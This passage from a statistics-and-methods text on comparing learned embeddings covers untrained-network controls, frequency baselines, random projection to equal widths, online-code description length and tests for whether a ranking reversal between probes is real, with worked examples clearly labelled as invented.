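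SynFlowNet learned something, since only the trained network can design good molecules, but the probes couldn't detect what it had learned. The test also used a single set of random weights, so the variation between untrained copies is unknown.

Svatko and colleagues found that the result of this control depends on the task. In matching related genes by the similarity of their cell images, untrained vision transformers did about as well as pretrained ones, and the results were stable across three random seeds. Pretrained networks were consistently better at matching images of cells treated with the same drug. Untrained scores also help judge how hard a task is. In predicting gene activity from tissue images, the best pretrained network reached a correlation of 0.68 for one skin cancer and 0.37 for one kidney cancer. The best untrained networks reached 0.34 and 0.12, so much of the difference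 between the two cancers was there before training.

Each architecture needs its own untrained copy, and the researcher has to tune the probe separately for that copy because its coordinates often have a different scale from the trained model's. The hospital choosing an embedding for its random forest can skip this control, because it only needs an embedding that works well with that classifier, whether the performance comes from the architecture or the training.

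Subtracting a control from a score adds the control's random error to the result. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to look for signs that language models had seen test questions during training, and subtracted an estimated baseline from the results. Across different data splits, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the distribution used for the significance test. When Braun included this variation, the only significant p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Selectivity and the lead over an untrained copy also involve subtracting a control, so it's worth repeating the control several times and including its variation in the error bars.

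### Simple features and equal widths

Comparing a trained model with simple features of the input shows whether a task needs the trained model. *Data-Scarce, Multi-Granular, Multimodal* (Xiao, Takano and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve ways of representing clusters of genes that make natural products. Some used DNA, others proteins, and the rest a list of the proteins' functional parts. Each kind of input had its own frequency-based baseline, so a model got no credit for merely having a more convenient input. Simple frequency features came first in 6 of the 15 combinations of task and data split.

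A single number can be a strong baseline. In the tissue images, the number of cells alone gave a correlation of 0.37 with gene activity in a prostate cancer, where the best pretrained network reached 0.49. For a colon cancer, the figures were 0.30 and 0.38. But an embedding that loses to simple features may still contain information the features lack, as HyenaDNA's did in the tests by Civale and colleagues.

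To remove the advantage that a wider embedding can have, the researcher can reduce both embeddings to the same number of coordinates. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces each embedding $z$ with 64 random weighted sums of its coordinates:

$$\tilde z = R^\top z, \qquad R_{ab} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1/64)$$

This variance keeps the vector's squared length the same on average. The paper uses the projection to see how much information remains in 64 numbers, but it works equally well for comparing embeddings of different widths. If A still leads B when both have 64 coordinates, the extra width A gives the probe can't fully explain its lead.

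If the lead disappears, the cause is less clear, because the projection may have discarded information that A kept in a few low-variance directions. The projection also mixes the coordinates, which removes any advantage a forest had from labels that follow single coordinates. The researcher should repeat the projection with several random matrices and report the full-width scores as well.

### Description length

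Two embeddings can reach the same final accuracy even though one needs many more labels. A learning curve, which plots the score against the number of training labels, shows this difference. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to summarise the curve in one number.

Imagine that a sender has all the embeddings and labels, while a receiver has only the embeddings. The sender transmits the first few labels with a fixed code. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next block. Each label costs the probe's log loss in bits, so good predictions make the message short. The two retrain the probe after each block until the receiver has every label. With $K$ classes and blocks that end at examples $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total is

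$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid z_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. This is the *online code*. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks, ending at 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100%.

An invented example shows how the code separates two embeddings that end up equal. There are 800 labels and two classes, so a fixed code would need 800 bits:

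| Labels | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B | Total bits, A | Total bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 40 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 60 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 | 100 |
| All | | | 300 | 410 |

By the last block, the probes predict equally well, but B's message is still 110 bits longer because its probe needed more examples to learn the pattern.

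If the final probe would have needed 0.25 bits per label on all 800 labels, the predictions account for 200 bits of each total. The remaining 100 bits for A and 210 for B come from learning the probe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this excess as the area between the learning curve and its final level, and calls a model simple if it needs few examples to learn. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the excess is an upper bound on the length of a description of the trained network, measured relative to the training algorithm.

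Probes for parts of speech reached 97.5% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 97.3% on its second, but the codes were 96,000 and 115,000 bits long. Which layer had the higher accuracy depended on the probe's random seed. The first layer led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and the second led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. The gap in code length stayed large over all five seeds.

Description length also corrected a misleading accuracy result on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which uses random tags. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a large network predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). But encoding the random tags took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones, so the real tags were much easier to learn.

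The method still depends on the probe. Voita and Titov found stable results over ten probe settings, but all ten were neural networks with one or two hidden layers, so the results may not hold for a forest or a linear probe. They also tested a *variational* code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. They concluded that it agrees with the online code, and it mostly does, but the two codes ranked ELMo's layers differently on two of seven tasks. On the task of naming the relation between two nouns, the first layer had the shorter variational code (8,000 bits against 8,400) and the second had the shorter online code (8,600 against 8,800).

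A single total can also hide learning curves that cross, as SwAV's and MSN's do. Xiao and colleagues found that their rankings also changed with the number of labels. Reporting the whole curve alongside the code length is therefore better, because someone with 2,000 labels can then compare the embeddings at that label count.

### Testing whether a reversal is real

Suppose, in an invented example, that a researcher compares A and B on ten independent tasks. On average, A leads B by 0.030 with logistic regression and trails by 0.020 with a forest. To test whether the probe affects the gap, the researcher computes one number per task:

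$$D = (A - B)_{\text{logistic}} - (A - B)_{\text{forest}}$$

These differences of differences average 0.050. If their standard deviation is 0.060, the standard error is $0.060/\sqrt{10} = 0.019$ and

$$t = \frac{0.050}{0.019} \approx 2.6$$

With ten tasks, a $t$ above 2.26 is significant at the 5% level, and the 95% interval for the average runs from 0.007 to 0.093. The gap between A and B therefore depends on the probe.

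This alone doesn't show that the ranking reverses. The result would be the same if A led by 0.050 with logistic regression and tied with the forest. A reversal also requires each gap to be distinguishable from zero, in opposite directions. Suppose the standard deviation over tasks is 0.045 for the logistic gap and 0.050 for the forest gap:

| Quantity | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead with logistic regression | +0.030 | −0.002 to +0.062 |
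| A's lead with the forest | −0.020 | −0.056 to +0.016 |
| Difference between the leads | +0.050 | +0.007 to +0.093 |

Both leads could be zero, so the researcher can say that the probe matters but not that it reverses the ranking. If the averages and standard deviations stayed the same, the forest gap would need 27 tasks to become significant.

The sample size in this comparison is the number of tasks. Running ten seeds on one task shows how much the fitting varies, but not whether the result would hold on another task, so the researcher should average over seeds before comparing the embeddings across tasks. Tasks that use the same data provide less evidence than the same number of tasks that use different data.

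With only one task, the researcher can compute $D$ from the paired predictions on each test example, or for each patient if the examples are grouped by patient. But error bars computed with the fitted probes held fixed leave out the variation from training them. In Braun's simulations with no real effect, resampling the examples while keeping the probe fixed gave false positives up to 9% of the time, while a permutation test that refitted the probe gave them 2% of the time. Repeating the training on different splits helps, but the splits overlap, so the results aren't independent.

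A large grid of embeddings and probes offers many chances to find a reversal. Five embeddings form ten pairs, and four probes form six pairs, which makes 60 possible reversals. If the researcher didn't name one in advance, a simple safeguard is to divide the significance threshold by 60 or to retest the most interesting reversal on new tasks.

Whether the gap between two embeddings shrinks or grows when the probe changes can also depend on how the gap is measured. If embeddings A and B have accuracies of 90% and 80% with one probe and 98% and 95% with another, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3. But B makes twice as many errors as A with the first probe and 2.5 times as many with the second, so A's relative lead grows. A reversal on a single task isn't ambiguous in this way, because the embedding with higher accuracy always makes fewer errors.

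### What each pattern of results supports

The table assumes that the researcher compared A and B with a linear probe and a forest, and that "clear" means distinguishable from zero after allowing for the number of tests:

| Pattern | Sentence the evidence permits |
|---|---|
| A leads clearly with both probes, and the gaps are not clearly different | "A was more separable than B with both probes on these tasks." |
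| A leads clearly with both probes, but by clearly more with the linear probe | "A was more separable with both probes, and its lead in accuracy was larger with the linear probe." |
| The gaps are clearly different, but at least one of them is not clear | "The gap between A and B depended on the probe, but we did not establish a reversal." |
| A leads clearly with the linear probe, and B leads clearly with the forest | "A was more separable with the linear probe, and B was more separable with the forest." |
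| Neither gap is clear, and neither is the difference between them | "We could not tell A and B apart." To call them equal, the intervals must also fall within a margin set in advance. |
| A fit stopped early, chose a setting at the edge of its search range or scored well below chance | "We draw no conclusion from this probe until we have repaired the fit for both embeddings." |
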